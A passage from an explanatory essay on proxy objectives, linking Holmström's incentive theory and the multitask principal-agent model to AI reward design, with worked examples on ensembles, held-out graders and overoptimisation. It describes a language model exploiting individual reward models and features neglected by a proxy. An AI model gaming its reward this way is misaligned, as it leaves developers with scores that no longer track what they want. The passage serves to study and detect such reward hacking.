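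Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to treat all the trade-offs in between as possible and to ask Alice before booking. The $6 flight, for instance, is the best choice if she values an hour at $1.33 to $3. Where the two sources agree, they want the assistant to act without asking, since otherwise it would rarely get anything done. They acknowledge that this is risky if the sources agree on something bad.

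### Two results from the economics of incentives

Economists have studied the same problem in how employers pay workers. An employer can't observe effort directly, so she pays for something she can measure. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that any measure with additional information about a worker's effort is valuable in the worker's contract. This is called the informativeness principle. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, he added that a contract should exclude measures with no such information.

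The reason is risk. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, and effort costs the worker half its square. He earns b for each unit of measured output, so he chooses an effort of b. The measure has an error variance of v, which makes his pay uncertain, and the employer has to compensate him for that. If the uncertainty costs b²v/2, the total benefit is

b − b²/2 − b²v/2

The benefit is largest when the bonus rate b equals 1/(1 + v). With proxy B as the only measure, v is 1, the best bonus rate is 0.5 and the benefit is 0.25. Combining A and B optimally reduces v to 0.33, which raises the best bonus rate to 0.75 and the benefit to 0.375. The employer can pay more for performance because less of the pay depends on luck.

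A measure can be informative even if the worker has no effect on it. When oil prices rise, nearly every oil company does well, so rivals' profits help show how much of a company's success was luck. By Holmström's principle, a chief executive's bonus should give rivals' profits a negative weight, like the second thermometer earlier. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that many real bonuses don't make this adjustment.

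The other result seems to point the opposite way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why employers often pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a teacher spends 5 hours a week preparing pupils for a test and 5 hours encouraging their curiosity, which nobody measures. Each unit of bonus for test results adds 2 hours of test preparation and takes 1 hour away from encouraging curiosity. The value to the pupils is the product of the two amounts of time, since neither activity is much use without the other.

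| Bonus | Hours on the test | Hours on curiosity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 13 |

A weak bonus is best here because it adds some hours of work without taking too many from curiosity. A strong bonus does harm, even though test preparation keeps increasing. If the bonus only moved hours from one task to the other, the best bonus would be zero.

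The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. A more precise measure reduces the harm from noise in pay, but it doesn't help with a task that nobody measures. In the example, the best bonus would still be 1.25 if the test measured preparation perfectly. But suppose the school could also measure curiosity, and each unit of bonus for it added 1 hour to curiosity and took 1 hour from the test. A bonus of 2 for each task would then lead to 7 hours and 5 hours, for a value of 35. A new measure is most valuable when it covers something the others leave out, and it can also make it safe to attach stronger incentives to the existing measures.

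The argument about risk doesn't apply directly to an AI system, which needs no compensation for uncertain rewards, although noise can still slow its training. The multitask argument is easier to apply, because it requires only that the system has limited resources and responds to its rewards. The features missing from the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model decline for the same reason as the pupils' curiosity.

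### Keeping a check outside the objective

A developer should keep at least one proxy out of the objective so that she can check whether the objective still works, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the proxies she optimises. For a language model, this could be a panel of experts who grade a small sample of answers. Holmström's principle might suggest putting every good proxy into the objective, but the employer in his model knows how each measure relates to effort, and a developer usually doesn't know how her proxies relate to what she wants.

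As with measurement, adding a grader with different errors helps more than adding several of the same kind. Three more graders like the first three would not change the selection. Suppose instead that a fourth grader with independent errors gives P a score of 6, Q a 3 and R a 2. The minimum now selects P. The plain mean still selects R, with 7.25, because the three similar graders outweigh the new one. If she first averages those three and then averages the result with the fourth score, P wins with 6, ahead of R with 5.5 and Q with 5.

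During training, she can compare the ensemble's scores with those of the graders she held out. Here is an invented example.

| Training steps | Ensemble's mean score | Standard deviation among its members | Held-out graders' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

Ordinary selection error produces a growing gap between the two scores, so the gap alone isn't alarming. The warning sign is that the held-out score falls after step 2,000 while the ensemble's score keeps rising. The ensemble's members still give similar scores, so they probably share the error, and switching from the mean to the minimum would not help.

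If reward models begin to disagree as a language model optimises their combined score, the language model may be exploiting individual reward models, and a more cautious rule for combining them is worth trying. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimised their mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the mean with a variance penalty.

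The held-out graders are useful only while nobody optimises against them, and using their scores to choose when to stop training is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model during training, and each held-out score has a standard error of 0.3. The version with the best score will look, on average, about 0.56 points better than it is. The developer should have the graders score a fresh sample of that version's answers before reporting a result.

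Stopping a little early usually lowers the true reward only slightly, because it changes slowly near its peak. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold reward peaked at 0.80 when the developer chose the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 25 would have given her 0.75.
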